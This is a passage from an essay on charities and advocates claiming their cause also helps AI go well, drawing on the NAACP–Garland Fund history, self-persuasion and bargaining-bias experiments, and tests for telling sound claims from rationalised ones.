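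A malaria specialist who declines to become a mediocre AI policy analyst may be making a sensible decision, not just clinging to an old cause. Redirecting researchers can still be a good investment for the funder, even when switching costs are high. Myers found that targeted grants may more than repay their extra cost because they attract more productive scientists.

### The NAACP and its largest donor

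Money can also change what an advocacy group does. In the early twentieth century, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), an American civil rights organisation, put most of its effort into fighting lynching and mob violence. It later became famous for its lawsuits against segregated schools, which led to the Supreme Court's 1954 decision in *Brown v. Board of Education*. The political scientist Megan Ming Francis argues in *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019) that a donor caused the change.

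The donor was the Garland Fund, which a group of left-wing activists set up in 1922 with about $1 million that a young heir did not want. Its directors mainly wanted to support organised labour and education. Francis read the minutes of the NAACP's board meetings (11 a year) from 1911 to 1940 and recorded how often they dealt with racial violence, education, voting and labour. Racial violence received the most attention every year until 1931, after which attention to education rose sharply.

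The minutes show when the agenda changed but not who changed it, since lawsuits about schools would have filled the meetings no matter who proposed them. Letters and plans from the period are better evidence of who was responsible. In 1924, James Weldon Johnson, an NAACP leader and the fund's only Black director, recommended five uses for its money, with the fight against lynching first and equal funding for Black schools last. In 1929, the directors stopped accepting applications and began to design projects themselves. Their first plan, for about $300,000, set aside only $10,000 to fight lynching. The $100,000 plan that replaced it in 1930 paid for lawsuits over schools, railway cars, juries and housing, and included nothing to fight lynching.

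The NAACP seems to have first tried describing its work differently. When the fund's directors wanted a stronger connection to labour, Walter White of the NAACP sent them a list of its work for Black workers. The list began with a Supreme Court case about twelve men whom an Arkansas court had condemned to death in a trial dominated by a mob. The fund still did not go back to funding work against racial violence. White eventually sent a draft along the lines suggested by Morris Ernst, a lawyer and one of the directors, and remarked that he had "no pride of authorship".

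The committee that proposed the grant, which included Johnson, also claimed priority for its cause, much as people now do for AI. It told a fund devoted to workers that a campaign for Black Southerners' constitutional rights was the largest contribution the fund could make to the working class. The board accepted the final plan by six votes to five.

The legal historian John Fabian Witt disputes that the fund captured the NAACP. *Francis and Witt on the NAACP and the Garland Fund* (Ernst, 2020) summarises his published exchange with Francis, in which he argued that the NAACP's leaders also steered the fund's money towards an agenda they already had. (This Ernst is a legal historian, not the fund's director.) The sums support Witt to some extent. According to *Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History* (Witt, 2022), the fund paid barely $30,000 of the promised $100,000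 after the 1929 crash, and the lawsuits took only 3% of everything it spent. Yet NAACP lawyers kept the campaign going for a quarter of a century, and they are unlikely to have done so for $30,000.

Francis could answer that a small sum at the right moment can set a course that people later follow for their own reasons. No foundation or large donor had supported the NAACP before the Garland Fund, so White and Johnson had little to bargain with. Witt (2025) also questions how sharp the break was in *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part I)*. In Witt's account, the campaign aimed to educate Black workers and protect them from violence so that they could organise, which would mean the NAACP changed its methods more than its purpose.

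Whether the fund steered the NAACP or the NAACP steered the fund, the NAACP took on new work. To ensure this, the fund chose the projects, and its representatives held three of the five seats on the committee that oversaw the grant.

### When money buys new work

A hypothetical charity shows why donors sometimes get a rewritten appeal and sometimes a real change in the work. Rewriting its appeal around AI would cost $5,000, and moving its staff and projects to AI would cost $400,000. A donor who reads only the appeal has a 30% chance of funding the charity if it changes just the appeal, and an 80% chance if it changes its work. A donor who inspects the projects never funds the charity if only the appeal has changed. The table counts the whole grant as gain.

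| Size of grant | Does the donor inspect the projects? | Expected gain from new words | Expected gain from new work | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | No | $55,000 | −$240,000 | New words |
| $200,000 | Yes | −$5,000 | −$240,000 | Carry on as before |
| $1 million | No | $295,000 | $400,000 | New work |
| $1 million | Yes | −$5,000 | $400,000 | New work |

It is easier for a charity to describe its work differently than to change it, so when grants are modest and donors don't look closely, we should expect charities to adopt new language and keep doing the same work. Closer scrutiny alone won't change the work, because a charity offered a small grant by a careful donor does best to carry on as before. Charities change their work only when the grant is large enough to cover the cost of the change.

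Many charities that now talk about AI are small and depend on a few donors, as the NAACP did. Their staff have also spent years learning one field, like Myers's scientists. The comparison with dotcom companies is weaker. A grantmaker can ask for a budget and a list of projects, and can refuse to pay again next year, while investors in 1999 could profit from a company name that meant nothing as long as other investors wanted the stock too. Someone who reads a charity's blog has no easy way to check its claims, and so is less like the grantmaker than like a voter reading climate aid statistics.

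Although a film festival does nothing for the climate, many claims of benefit to the AI transition are probably true. The 31% of marked aid projects that had nothing to do with climate change therefore can't be used to estimate how many charities are wrong about AI. Even in climate aid, the marker was some evidence that a project addressed climate change, since projects that limited emissions were 34 to 42 percentage points more likely to carry it than projects that did not.

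The studies of scientists suggest that most redirected charities will probably choose the AI topic nearest to what they already do, as the Legal Priorities Project did when it narrowed its work to AI law. A donor who wants work on an AI problem far from any existing charity's expertise may do better to fund new people than to pay old organisations to change topics.

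## Why do sincere advocates reach this conclusion, and does that count against it?

Many people who say their cause helps AI go well seem to mean it, whereas an official who labels a festival of love films as climate aid probably doesn't believe the films will limit climate change. Some advocates made the claim before it could bring them money. Arguing for the claim may be one reason they believe it. In experiments, debaters, law students and negotiators who had to argue for a position started to believe it, sometimes within minutes.

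### Believing one's own brief

This is hard to study in working advocates because they chose their causes. In *Self-Persuasion* (2021; journal version 2022), Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele surveyed 473 debaters at four international competitions, where the organisers randomly assigned each team to one side of a motion. One motion held that states should fund geoengineering aggressively instead of trying to limit climate change. The teams then had 15 minutes to prepare and could not look anything up.

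Just before they spoke, the debaters estimated how likely certain factual statements were to be true. Each statement, if true, would help one side. They also estimated the chance that the motion's supporters would win most of the debates in the other rooms. This question excluded their own room so that debaters' opinions of their own talent wouldn't affect their answers. Accurate answers improved their chance of a cash prize.

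At the start of the tournament, the future supporters and opponents gave the same answers about the facts on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, they were about 7 percentage points apart on the facts and 6 points apart on who would win. An hour of hearing the other side did not close these gaps, which were then about 5 and 8 points, and most of the gap on the facts remained the next day. Raising the prize from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. More experienced debaters showed about half as much bias on the facts, but just as much on which side had the better case.

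These effects are modest. The judges, who had no side to defend, gave answers about halfway between the two teams, so each team had moved only about 4 points. The effect was several times larger for some motions than for others, and before the debate it hardly changed which charities the debaters wanted to support. Even so, the side debaters drew at random affected their factual beliefs more than their politics did, though most of them leaned left, so politics had less room to divide them. A charity director argues for the same cause for years, which could make the bias much stronger, but she also has years to learn the facts. We can't tell from these debates which matters more, because no debater kept one motion for long enough.

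Part of the explanation is that, on average, the debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and did not fully allow for having looked harder on one side. This accounted for about 44% of the bias in their confidence and 14% of the bias in their factual beliefs. Similarly, someone who spends an afternoon listing ways that malaria nets might help with AI will end up with a long list, and may forget that she never looked as hard for reasons they might not help.

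Sincerity can also help advocates raise money. *Persuasion and self-persuasion* (2020), a blog post by two of the three economists, describes an earlier experiment of theirs. People who learned that they could earn money by convincing others they had done well on a test became more confident that they had, and this confidence made them more convincing. If donors respond in the same way, fundraisers who believe what they say will raise more money and keep their jobs longer.

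Michelle Hutchinson had described the charity version of this years before the tournament study, in a comment under Lewis's 2016 essay. She ran Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to effective charities. She was deeply unsure which cause was best, but people assumed that she would say extreme poverty and kept asking her to defend that view. The organisers of one conference wanted her on a panel as the speaker for poverty, beside a speaker for animals and a speaker for existential risk. (In the end she spoke on building the movement.)

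Hutchinson concluded that someone who seems to claim that fighting poverty is the best way to improve the far future may only be presenting the strongest case for it because they were asked to. She also concluded that people who do this often enough can come to believe the case, so she disliked panels that ask speakers to argue for a cause. Another reader doubted that equal and opposite partisans were more likely to reach the truth than panellists who tried to be impartial. The debating tournaments support both of them, since debaters learned more of the other side's arguments but the gap between the two sides' beliefs remained.

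When the organizers of an AI conference invite one speaker for global health, one for animals and one for better government, each speaker has to explain how their cause helps AI go well. The organizers don't ask any of them to work out whether their cause belongs at the conference.

### Learning one's side before reading the evidence

Most advocates for older causes had a side before they read much about AI. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues tested whether that order matters in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). The economist David Autor describes the design in his lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006). Pairs of people read the same 27 pages of testimony from a Texas lawsuit, in which a motorcyclist wanted $100,000 from a driver. They guessed what the judge had awarded, with a small bonus for coming close, and then had half an hour to settle.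 Some learned whether they were the motorcyclist or the driver before they read the testimony, while the others learned only after they had read it and made their guesses.

The pairs who knew their roles from the start read the evidence in their own favour and settled less often. The researchers had expected this, because people find it easier to interpret information in a biased way than to change a fair estimate they have already made.

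Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment and found a much smaller effect on settlements, in the same direction. One of their statistical tests favoured no effect at all, though they still counted the replication as a success. The bias in people's judgements replicated better, at about half its original size according to Schwardmann and colleagues. Hippel and Hoeppner also found that people who knew their roles gave more weight to the legal arguments on their own side, and that this explained why they settled less.

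By this account, an animal advocate who reads about AI after fifteen years of campaigning learned her role before she considered the arguments. She can get every fact about AI right and still be biased, if the arguments linking animals to AI seem stronger to her than they would to a newcomer.

Warning people about the bias does not seem to help. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, report that negotiators who had heard about it expected their opponents to be biased but thought themselves immune. Readers of an essay on suspicious convergence could easily react the same way.

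A different remedy worked much better in the same lawsuit. The researchers asked half of a group of business students to write down the weaknesses of their own case before they negotiated. Only 4% of those pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others, and the average gap between the two sides' guesses about the judge's award fell from about $21,800 to $4,700. The result is striking, but it comes from only 49 pairs and may not carry over to other settings. Spamann (2024) found that law students favoured the side they had been given after 40 minutes or less, and that a simple intervention did not eliminate this bias.

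Cause and effect are harder to separate outside the laboratory. Practising lawyers also expect too much for their own clients, but as Spamann notes, they have some choice about whom to represent. Charity staff have more choice, and while some came to believe in their cause through working for it, others took the job because they already believed. The experiments show that working for a side can strengthen people's belief in it, but they can't show how much of an advocate's confidence comes from this effect.

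### When every consideration agrees

Advocates also have a moral reason to want the two aims to coincide. A campaigner may think battery cages are an atrocity and also accept that AI will decide the fate of far more animals than are in cages today. She then faces a painful choice between helping hens now and helping those future animals, unless her campaign also helps AI go well.

Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, argue that people often escape moral conflicts by changing their beliefs about the facts. They asked people about invented dilemmas, such as the trolley problem, in which killing one person would save several others, and about real ones, such as the death penalty. The more immoral people thought an act was in itself, the less good they expected it to do. The causation could run the other way, since people who think executions deter nobody have more reason to call them wrong.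 But in a third study, people read essays about whether the death penalty is right or wrong in itself. The essays didn't mention its effects, yet they changed readers' beliefs about its benefits and drawbacks.

According to Pacific Standard's *Red 'Facts,' Blue 'Facts'*, the pattern was stronger in people who had firm moral convictions and thought they were well informed. Many people who run charities fit this description.

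Advocates' friends may not correct them when they reach this conclusion on weak evidence. *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* reports three studies in which people treated moral considerations as a legitimate reason to believe something the evidence did not support. Most people at an animal charity have good reasons for wanting their work to help AI go well, and criticizing the claim that it does can feel disloyal to the animals.

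The psychologist Jonathan Baron calls the general habit "belief overkill". People who favour one side come to think that every consideration favours it, even when the considerations are unrelated. The political scientist Robert Jervis gives the example of the debate over banning nuclear tests. Supporters of a ban tended to believe that the tests seriously endangered health, would not improve weapons much, and increased international tension. Opponents tended to believe the reverse on all three points, even though whether fallout causes cancer has no bearing on whether a test improves a warhead.

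In *Belief Overkill in Political Judgments* (2009), Baron asked people about imaginary election candidates. How they judged a candidate's position on one issue depended partly on whether they liked the candidate's other positions. Occasionally, they counted the same position against one candidate and in favour of another they preferred.

If five unrelated considerations each had an even chance of favouring a cause, all five would favour it only about 3% of the time. The share is higher for real causes, because people tend to take up causes that several considerations favour. But an advocate for health work who believes that it saves the most lives, does the most for economic growth, prepares societies for AI and carries no risk of speeding AI up should wonder why she has found nothing that counts against it. She would still have an excellent reason to fund bed nets without the last two beliefs.

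### What an advocate's argument is worth

The account so far concerns why people believe the claim, and a belief can be true even if people came to hold it for bad reasons. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Lewis was careful to say that if Oliver is biased in favour of the opera, it does not follow that he is wrong or that his arguments are bad.

Lewis also thought it foolish to judge the arguments without considering who made them. He imagined someone who is unsure whether God exists and asks a friendly Christian apologist for the reasons on each side. The apologist will probably present the evidence in a way that favours belief, so the listener should discount the overall impression, even if each argument sounds convincing.

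The source of an argument matters more when readers can check less of it. A reader can check a mathematical proof line by line and ignore who wrote it. But the case that health work is among the best ways to help the AI transition depends on which effects the advocate looked for, which objections she mentioned, and which alternatives she compared. A reader cannot discover what she left out by reading more carefully.

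Lewis accepted that ignoring a partisan altogether is sometimes reasonable, because time is short and little of what the partisan says would count as evidence after allowing for bias. Usually, though, he advised Eleanor to keep talking to Oliver, since she might be mistaken about his bias, and a biased person can still know something useful. He was less keen on her telling Oliver that he was biased, because Oliver could say the same about her and they would stop discussing the opera.

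In *Irrelevant Influences* (2018), the philosopher Katia Vavova considers what people should do when they learn that one of their own beliefs has a suspect history. She discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that people who had studied at Oxford, as he had, mostly accepted a certain distinction in the philosophy of language, while people who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected it. If he had gone to Harvard, he would probably have rejected it too. Where he studied influenced his belief but had no bearing on whether it was true.

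This discovery alone did not oblige Cohen to give up the belief. Vavova points out that if it did, people would have to give up nearly everything they believe, because upbringing and accident influence almost all of it. Nor can we demand that people prove their own reliability from scratch, since nobody can. On her view, the discovery matters to the extent that it gives someone good independent reason to think they are mistaken, meaning a reason that does not take the disputed belief for granted.

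So a health advocate can agree that she would think differently if she had become a vet, and still keep her view. The experiments give her a better reason for doubt, because they show, without assuming anything about health or AI, that people in her position tend to err in a particular direction. Another such reason is that one project is unlikely to be best for two aims. She doesn't have to abandon the claim, but she should be less sure of it than her arguments make her feel.

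A rough calculation shows how much less sure an outsider should be when a persuasive case comes from an advocate rather than a neutral analyst. Suppose a charity's programme has a 7% chance of being among the very best for AI, like a top-scoring project in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.5. Suppose also that an advocate would produce a persuasive case 90% of the time if the claim were true and 60% if it were false. A neutral analyst, who knows the field less well and has less reason to try, would produce one 60% of the time if the claim were true but only 10% if it were false.

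Out of 1,000 such claims, 70 are true and 930 are false.

| | Advocate | Neutral analyst |
|---|---|---|
| True claims that get a persuasive case | 63 | 42 |
| False claims that get a persuasive case | 558 | 93 |
| Chance the claim is true, given a persuasive case | 10% | 31% |
| Chance the claim is true, given no persuasive case | 2% | 3% |

A persuasive essay from the advocate raises the chance that the claim is true from 7% to about 10%, while the same essay from the analyst raises it to about 31%. These inputs are guesses. The comparison doesn't depend on thinking badly of the advocate. She is better than the analyst at finding a persuasive case when the claim is true, as we would expect from someone who knows the field. Her essay is weaker evidence because she is also much better at finding one when the claim is false.

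By this calculation, an advocate's bias does not count against her conclusion. However biased she is, her essay never lowers the chance that the claim is true below the initial 7%. In the worst case, she would write an equally good essay whether or not the claim was true, and a reader should then stay at 7%. Bias can only take away support that the essay seemed to give. A reader who took the author for a neutral analyst, and then found out that she ran the charity, should lower their estimate from 31% to 10%. That may feel like evidence against the claim, but the reader is only correcting the earlier mistake of thinking her neutral.

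In Lewis's terms, the 7% reflects how surprising the convergence is, and the 60% reflects how suspicious it is. Someone who lowers their confidence in the claim to 7% because such coincidences are rare, and then lowers it again because the advocate is biased, has lowered it too much.

Having many advocates can make a conclusion look better supported than it is. If ten advocates each wrote a persuasive essay, and the essays were independent evidence, the chance that their conclusion is true would rise from 7% to 81%. But people who attend the same conferences mostly repeat one another's arguments, and ten essays making the same argument are little more evidence than one. Audiences also seldom hear from colleagues who tried to make the case and gave up.

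An advocate's failure to make the case, however, is more informative than an analyst's. In the table, it lowers the chance from 7% to under 2%, a larger drop than the analyst's failure would cause, because the advocate had a strong motive to succeed. The LessWrong post's doubts about AI work centred on animals are therefore stronger evidence than the same doubts from someone who had never cared about animals.

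### The same charge against people who work on AI

Lewis could find no good example of suspicious convergence among people who worked on the far future, but there are plenty now. We should expect an AI safety researcher to say that AI safety research is good for the AI transition, since that is its purpose. The convergence is suspicious when someone concludes that the particular work they already enjoy or get paid for is what safety needs most.

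A commenter on Lewis's essay suggested adding to his list the claim that building enormous language models is both a good way to make AI more capable and the best way to make it safe. The serious argument for this is that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the most capable models, so people who want to study that behaviour need access to them. That is a decent case that building such models helps with safety. To show that it should be the priority, a company would have to show that its researchers could not do the same work on somebody else's models, and that what they learn outweighs the harm of speeding up the race. It would also have to explain why the safest course is the one its investors want. By the reasoning in the table, the company's essay on the subject should shift a reader's view about as much as a health charity's would.

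A dispute from 2025 shows how hard it is to establish that self-interest has biased a particular person's judgement. Three people left Epoch AI, a research group that forecasts AI progress and had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, to start Mechanize, a company that supplied training data to help AI replace human workers. Chris Leong, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, accused the three of cashing in on the AI boom and bet that their strategic case was "paper-thin". A critic in the same discussion said money can distort people's judgement while they sincerely believe they decided for other reasons, but admitted having no way to know whether that had happened here.

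One of the founders, Matthew Barnett, replied that faster AI would bring large medical and economic benefits to people alive today, without predictably causing long-term harm big enough to outweigh them. Barnett disagreed with his critics about the risk. This is not suspicious convergence in Lewis's sense, because he did not grant that safety mattered most and then conclude that a start-up was the best way to achieve it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought one of the attacks misrepresented Barnett. But Greenblatt had sympathy for the view that, even for people who shared the founders' opinions, the company was unlikely to be the best altruistic option because something else would probably achieve more. This is the better criticism, and it doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

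Another commenter worried that optimists about AI can easily find well-paid work that depends on their staying optimistic. The same is now true of pessimists. A safety researcher who decided the risk was small would have to give up their salary and would probably lose some friends.

The forecasts that make AI look urgent come partly from people with the same problem. In the discussion of Mechanize, Yarrow Bouchard asked how a group could forecast AGI well if it hired only people already committed to the view that AGI was coming soon. Such a group would publish persuasive reports about short timelines whether or not those timelines were right. Leong replied that he had not proposed hiring only such people and wanted forecasting groups to have a range of views. But a group that hires people less worried about AI runs the risk that they will leave and build it, as happened at Epoch. One of Mechanize's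 founders expected AGI to take 30 to 40 years. Readers have some protection here that they lack with claims about health or animals, because they can check a forecast of what AI will be able to do next year once that year has passed, and judge the group by its record.

That answer doesn't work for choices within AI safety. Suppose a mathematician joins the field and concludes that it most needs new mathematics, while a former civil servant concludes that it most needs regulation. Either could be right, but if everyone concludes that the field most needs the skill they already had, most of them are wrong. Their one good defence is that people work harder and better at what they enjoy, so mathematics may well be the best contribution this mathematician can make, even if the field needs something else more. That is a reason for the mathematician to choose mathematics, but a donor deciding between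 mathematics and regulation would need to hear from someone who can't do mathematics that it matters more.

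## How can a reader tell a sound claim from a rationalised one?

Readers seldom hear from someone with no stake in the answer, so they have to judge a claim partly by how the advocate reached it. In his 2016 essay, Lewis gave Eleanor several ways to check Oliver's reasoning and her own, and the essay's readers added more. These tests matter most when a charity claims its cause should take priority, or asks for money that only such priority would justify.

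### Did the plans change?

Lewis advised Eleanor to watch for beliefs that don't change when they should. If someone becomes convinced that AI matters more than almost anything else but keeps the same job, donations and favourite projects, the new conviction probably played no part in those choices.

Some animal advocates have rearranged their plans. *What Animal Interventions are Fast Enough for Short AI Timelines?* looks at how soon each of the main interventions could help an animal in the best case. Ranking existing projects by speed can put a quick one above a slow corporate pledge. *How should we adapt animal advocacy to near-term AGI* recommends that, if AI starts to improve explosively, advocates focus on the people and governments who influence the values of AI systems, and do less broad public advocacy.

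A plan can change because of AI and still be a bad plan. Another campaigner started from much the same premise and also changed plans, but in nearly the opposite direction. They concluded that public campaigns matter more than before, because AI systems learn from the news coverage and online discussion that campaigns produce. This campaigner had spent most of a decade on attention-grabbing public campaigns before losing faith in them, so thinking about AI had led them back to a method they once favoured.

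The test can also be unfair to people who were right to stay in their field. Switching fields takes a lot of time and effort, and specialists who move to a distant one often do worse work. Outside events can make a project more valuable without giving its managers a reason to redesign it.

### What did the advocate compare it with?

Lewis noticed that advocates of an old cause tended to end their argument once they had called direct work on the far future speculative. This is motivated stopping, or ending an inquiry as soon as it supports the conclusion one wants. A bed net's effect on the far future is also speculative, even though its benefit to a child is not, and Lewis knew of no work showing that this effect was less speculative than that of direct work.

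A quick way to spot rationalisation is to apply every objection to both causes. If a health advocate rejects AI safety research because nobody can measure its results, she should ask how anyone would measure a clinic's effect on AI policy.

Lewis also asked Oliver whether the arts are the most important part of human welfare and, if so, why opera rather than literature. Both questions work well for claims about AI. A health charity could ask whether a country's health matters more for coping with AI than its courts or tax system do. If it does, the charity still has to explain why its own clinics are the best way to improve health.

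An advocate can make the comparison and still get it wrong, by choosing a weak rival or numbers that favour their own cause. ALLFED pointed to published analyses that favoured its work over AI safety, which is more than most groups offer, but a reader would still want to know who chose the inputs. Small charities can't compare themselves with everything, and can reasonably leave that job to a funder as long as they don't claim to know the result.

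### Did the claim come before the money?

If an organisation made its argument years before donors cared about AI, it did not invent the argument to please them. In the 2016 announcement, Salamon wrote that CFAR had been planning partly around AI safety since before *The Economist*, *Newsweek* and President Obama were discussing it. An organisation can easily claim this afterwards, so old class schedules and grant applications are better evidence than anyone's memory.

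If advocates made the claim before donors took an interest in AI, they weren't simply chasing money, but they may still have rationalised out of attachment to their cause. A claim made after donors became interested proves little, since advances in AI can persuade advocates and donors at the same time.

A reader can also ask what the advocate lost by making the claim. The small donor who stopped giving to CFAR over its announcement had already been holding back, because its staff seemed to favour certain causes. This donor offered to give a neutral organisation more than they had ever given to CFAR. Losing supporters is usually a sign of sincerity, but losing a few modest donations is weak evidence of it if the same claim pleases a funder who gives a million dollars.

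### Who accepts it, and which cause did they meet first?

Lewis proposed studying beliefs the way epidemiologists study disease. If people who already loved opera are much more likely than others to think it best for human welfare, bias is a natural explanation. Oliver could answer that opera lovers simply know more about opera. Lewis suggested three ways to separate insider knowledge from insider bias:

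- Check the insiders' record on related questions. If they often predict where expert opinion will move, they probably do know something.
- See which way people move. If the best thinkers tend to leave opera for malaria charities, that counts against the opera.
- Compare people who met the causes in different orders. If those who met opera first are more likely to believe Oliver's claim than those who started with human welfare, one group or the other is probably biased.

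Lewis warned that selection can distort these patterns. He thought he had seen more people move from global poverty to the far future than the other way, but global poverty is much better known, so most people hear about it first. He also thought that people who worked on the far future tended to be better informed, but obscure ideas tend to reach well-informed people.

Suppose 1,000 people start out in global poverty and 50 in AI safety. Later, 10% of the first group decide that AI matters more, and 40% of the second group decide that poverty does. Then 100 people move towards AI and only 20 move away, even though the share who switched to poverty is four times as large. Comparing shares is therefore better than comparing totals, but it can still mislead, because the 50 people who started in AI safety are probably unusual in other ways.

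Many newcomers now encounter AI before other causes. *Imprinting my mistake in cause prioritization* is a first-person account of having to choose a pressing problem for a worksheet in the summer before university. The writer knew nothing about AI but chose AI safety because it came first on the 80,000 Hours website and seemed to suit someone who liked maths. Finding reasons for the choice was easy. The writer later calculated that 1% of a career is about 800 hours, and admitted spending fewer than 100 on comparing causes. Comparing them now was unappealing, partly because the writer had AI safety work lined up for the summer and didn't want to regret it.

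A university group could test whether the order in which people learn about causes affects their views by introducing half its new members to AI first and the other half to global health first. If a year later 30% of the health-first half and 10% of the AI-first half thought health work was a priority for making AI go well, the order would clearly matter, though the gap would not show which half was right.

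Neutral judges are hard to find. The lawyer who objected to CFAR's new focus pointed out that he worked on homelessness and preferred a general school of reasoning, while the mathematicians and engineers who had spent years on AI preferred a specialised one. He saw no good way to settle the disagreement because he thought it came mainly from each side's background.

Doubts from insiders deserve more weight, as the last section explained. In the post *AI and animal welfare*, someone who spent several years at animal advocacy organisations tentatively questions the argument for including animal welfare in AI companies' benchmarks and written principles, and asks for pushback. Outsiders may reject a claim because they haven't looked at it closely, but that is a less likely explanation here.

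### Is the advocate surprised, and what would change their mind?

A reader of Lewis's essay thought anyone who discovers that opera maximises human welfare should be amazed. If Oliver presents the result as obvious, he probably hasn't noticed how unlikely it was.

Another reader quoted the economist David Friedman, who noticed that libertarian philosophy, economics and the common law all lead to roughly similar systems of rights. Friedman called this puzzling and set out to explain it. An advocate who finds that a malaria charity is also among the best ways to help with AI should be just as puzzled, and look for a common cause or a mistake.

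Surprise is easy to fake, though, and it fades in people who have believed something for years. A better test is to ask what evidence would make the advocate give up the claim. An animal charity might say it will stop describing its campaigns as AI work if a model trained on coverage of them treats animals no better than one trained on ordinary news.

The campaigner who favoured publicity did something close to this. The campaigner had suggested that one line about animals in Anthropic's constitution had improved its models' scores, but after looking further withdrew the explanation and added a note saying so. Some honest claims don't allow this, because some effects on the AI transition will become visible only when it is too late to act on them. An advocate may then have to name an early sign that is only loosely connected to the outcome.

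### Three claims compared

The table applies the tests to three claims from earlier sections.

| Test | CFAR's 2016 argument | Existing farm-animal campaigns as AI work | Controls on biological materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the plans change? | Partly: AI programmes grew to about half of workshop output | No | The controls did not, but their rank among biosecurity projects rose |
| Did anyone compare it with the alternatives? | Not with closing the school and funding research | Yes, and direct work on AI values usually looks better | Only partly: reliable safeguards on AI systems might do more |
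| Did the claim come before the money? | The motive did, but the announcement followed two grants | Yes, the argument dates from 2013 | No, the example dates from 2025 |
| Do people without a stake accept it? | Divided, even among people worried about AI | Two outside reviewers defended campaigns only for their near-term benefits to animals | It came from researchers who compare causes |
| What would refute it? | The announcement named nothing | A training experiment, not yet run | Finding that attackers already have the knowledge, or can get round the controls |
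| Verdict | Some benefit likely, priority not shown | Some benefit possible, priority unsupported | Good case that AI raises their value, priority depends on other safeguards |

The animal campaigns do best on timing and worst on whether the advocates changed their plans. Timing should count for little here, because nobody disputes that the advocates are sincere. The deciding point is that direct work on the values of AI systems looks more promising than trying to influence those values through supermarket campaigns.

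Controls on biological materials have the opposite pattern. The claim is recent, and the rule that stops someone buying a dangerous ingredient is the same as before. But Clatterbuck gave a reason for moving the controls up from the middle of the list, and that change deserves more trust than a new argument for an old favourite. Whether the controls are a priority depends on how well AI companies can stop their systems from helping attackers, which the tests can't measure.

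CFAR is the hardest to judge. It changed much of its work, and Salamon limited the claim by saying it was partly about what CFAR in particular could do. But several people who thought AI safety was extremely important told CFAR that it should stay neutral for that reason, since an open focus on AI might put off useful participants. One person who had enjoyed a workshop told Salamon they had been willing to come partly because CFAR was separate from MIRI. These critics shared CFAR's aim but doubted its method, so we can't attribute their objections to a preference for another cause.

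When the tests disagree about whether a cause deserves priority, the comparison with alternatives should usually count most, because it bears on whether the claim is true, whoever makes it. The date of the claim and the advocate's history mainly help a reader judge how much to rely on the advocate's word.

### A separate budget for each aim

Donors can avoid much of the problem by paying for each aim separately. In *Purchase fuzzies and utilons separately*, Eliezer Yudkowsky gives this advice to an imaginary new billionaire who wants to feel good, impress friends and help the world. The billionaire should give $10,000 anonymously to a struggling student for the warm feeling, and $100,000 to a fashionable prize for status. The rest should go wherever the billionaire coldly calculates it will do the most good, and should be at least 20 times the gift to the student. Yudkowsky thought a single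 gift meant to achieve all three aims would achieve none of them well.

The same reasoning applies to a donor who cares about both animals and AI. Suppose that, for each dollar, a combined project does 60% as much for animals as the best animal project and 30% as much for AI as the best AI project. If she gave 60% of her money to the best animal project and 40% to the best AI project, she would do just as much for animals and more for AI. The combined project is worth funding only if its two percentages add up to more than 100. (This assumes that each dollar does as much good as the last and that neither specialised project helps the other aim. If they do help, the combined project has to do better still.)

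One of Lewis's readers applied the idea to Let's Fund, a crowdfunding project he had been running that tried both to move money to effective causes and to do research. He decided he needed to focus on one aim, and gave the project a lower priority.

Whole organisations can also split. In a comment on Salamon's announcement, a reader suggested that a new group work on thinking skills for AI safety while CFAR went on teaching reasoning in general, much as Open Philanthropy had split off from GiveWell without replacing it. Salamon guessed that there wasn't enough money or staff for a second good organisation, but she said that Julia Galef was about to launch a small project under CFAR that would take no position on AI. A charity too small to split can at least keep separate accounts and report its results for each aim separately.

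### A plan made only for AI, and a sceptic to read it

A funder can ask an applicant what it would do if it cared only about the AI transition. *Animals in AI-transformed futures* does something similar for animal advocates. It collects interventions designed for a world that AI transforms within about seven years, and leaves out any that already seemed promising without such a change, such as improving animals' welfare on farms that use precision technology. A charity whose current programme looks nothing like the list has some reason to doubt that the programme suits such a world.

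A list that excludes old projects can't show whether any of them deserve a place on it. A fairer method is to have someone rank the old and new projects together without knowing which are which.

A reader of Salamon's announcement imagined a more thorough test. Two copies of CFAR start with the same staff, but one teaches reasoning for its own sake and the other teaches it for AI safety. After two years without contact, each writes a curriculum for the other. If the first copy's course for AI researchers were better than the second copy's own, the narrower aim would have been a handicap. A funder could approximate this test by paying two small teams to design a programme for the same group of students and telling only one team that the aim is AI safety.

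A sceptic should then read the plan. The funder should choose the sceptic, because an advocate will tend to pick a gentle one, and should pay the same fee whatever the sceptic concludes. Someone who has left the field is a good candidate, since they know where its arguments are weak. They may also have a grudge, so the advocate should get a chance to reply. Anima International did much of this when it asked West for advice.

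### Admitting an attachment

Advocates can make their claims easier to judge by saying they care about their original cause for its own sake. *How we can make it easier to change your mind about cause areas* suggests that many people in effective altruism are emotionally attached to a cause but hide it for fear of looking irrational. If they could admit it, they would have less need to find an argument about AI that supports their cause.

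Lewis gave the example of someone who says that research on wild animal suffering looks best by the movement's standards, but that they will do something else because the idea is so far from common sense. Nobody could accuse this person of suspicious convergence, because they openly say that the movement's standards conflict with common sense.

Holding two aims is hard to explain. In a comment on *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission* (Zolayvar, 2016), Salamon wrote that CFAR should be about "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk", but admitted she hadn't worked out how to say this clearly. Around the same time, she wrote in a footnote for CFAR that most failures of this kind, such as promising to finish a project by Tuesday and not doing it, come from poor planning rather than deviousness.

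Another of Lewis's readers pointed out that openness has its own danger. If Oliver says that he simply values opera, he may treat every criticism as irrelevant. His attachment to opera is a good reason for him to spend his own money on it, but not for Eleanor to spend hers.

### The cost of too much suspicion

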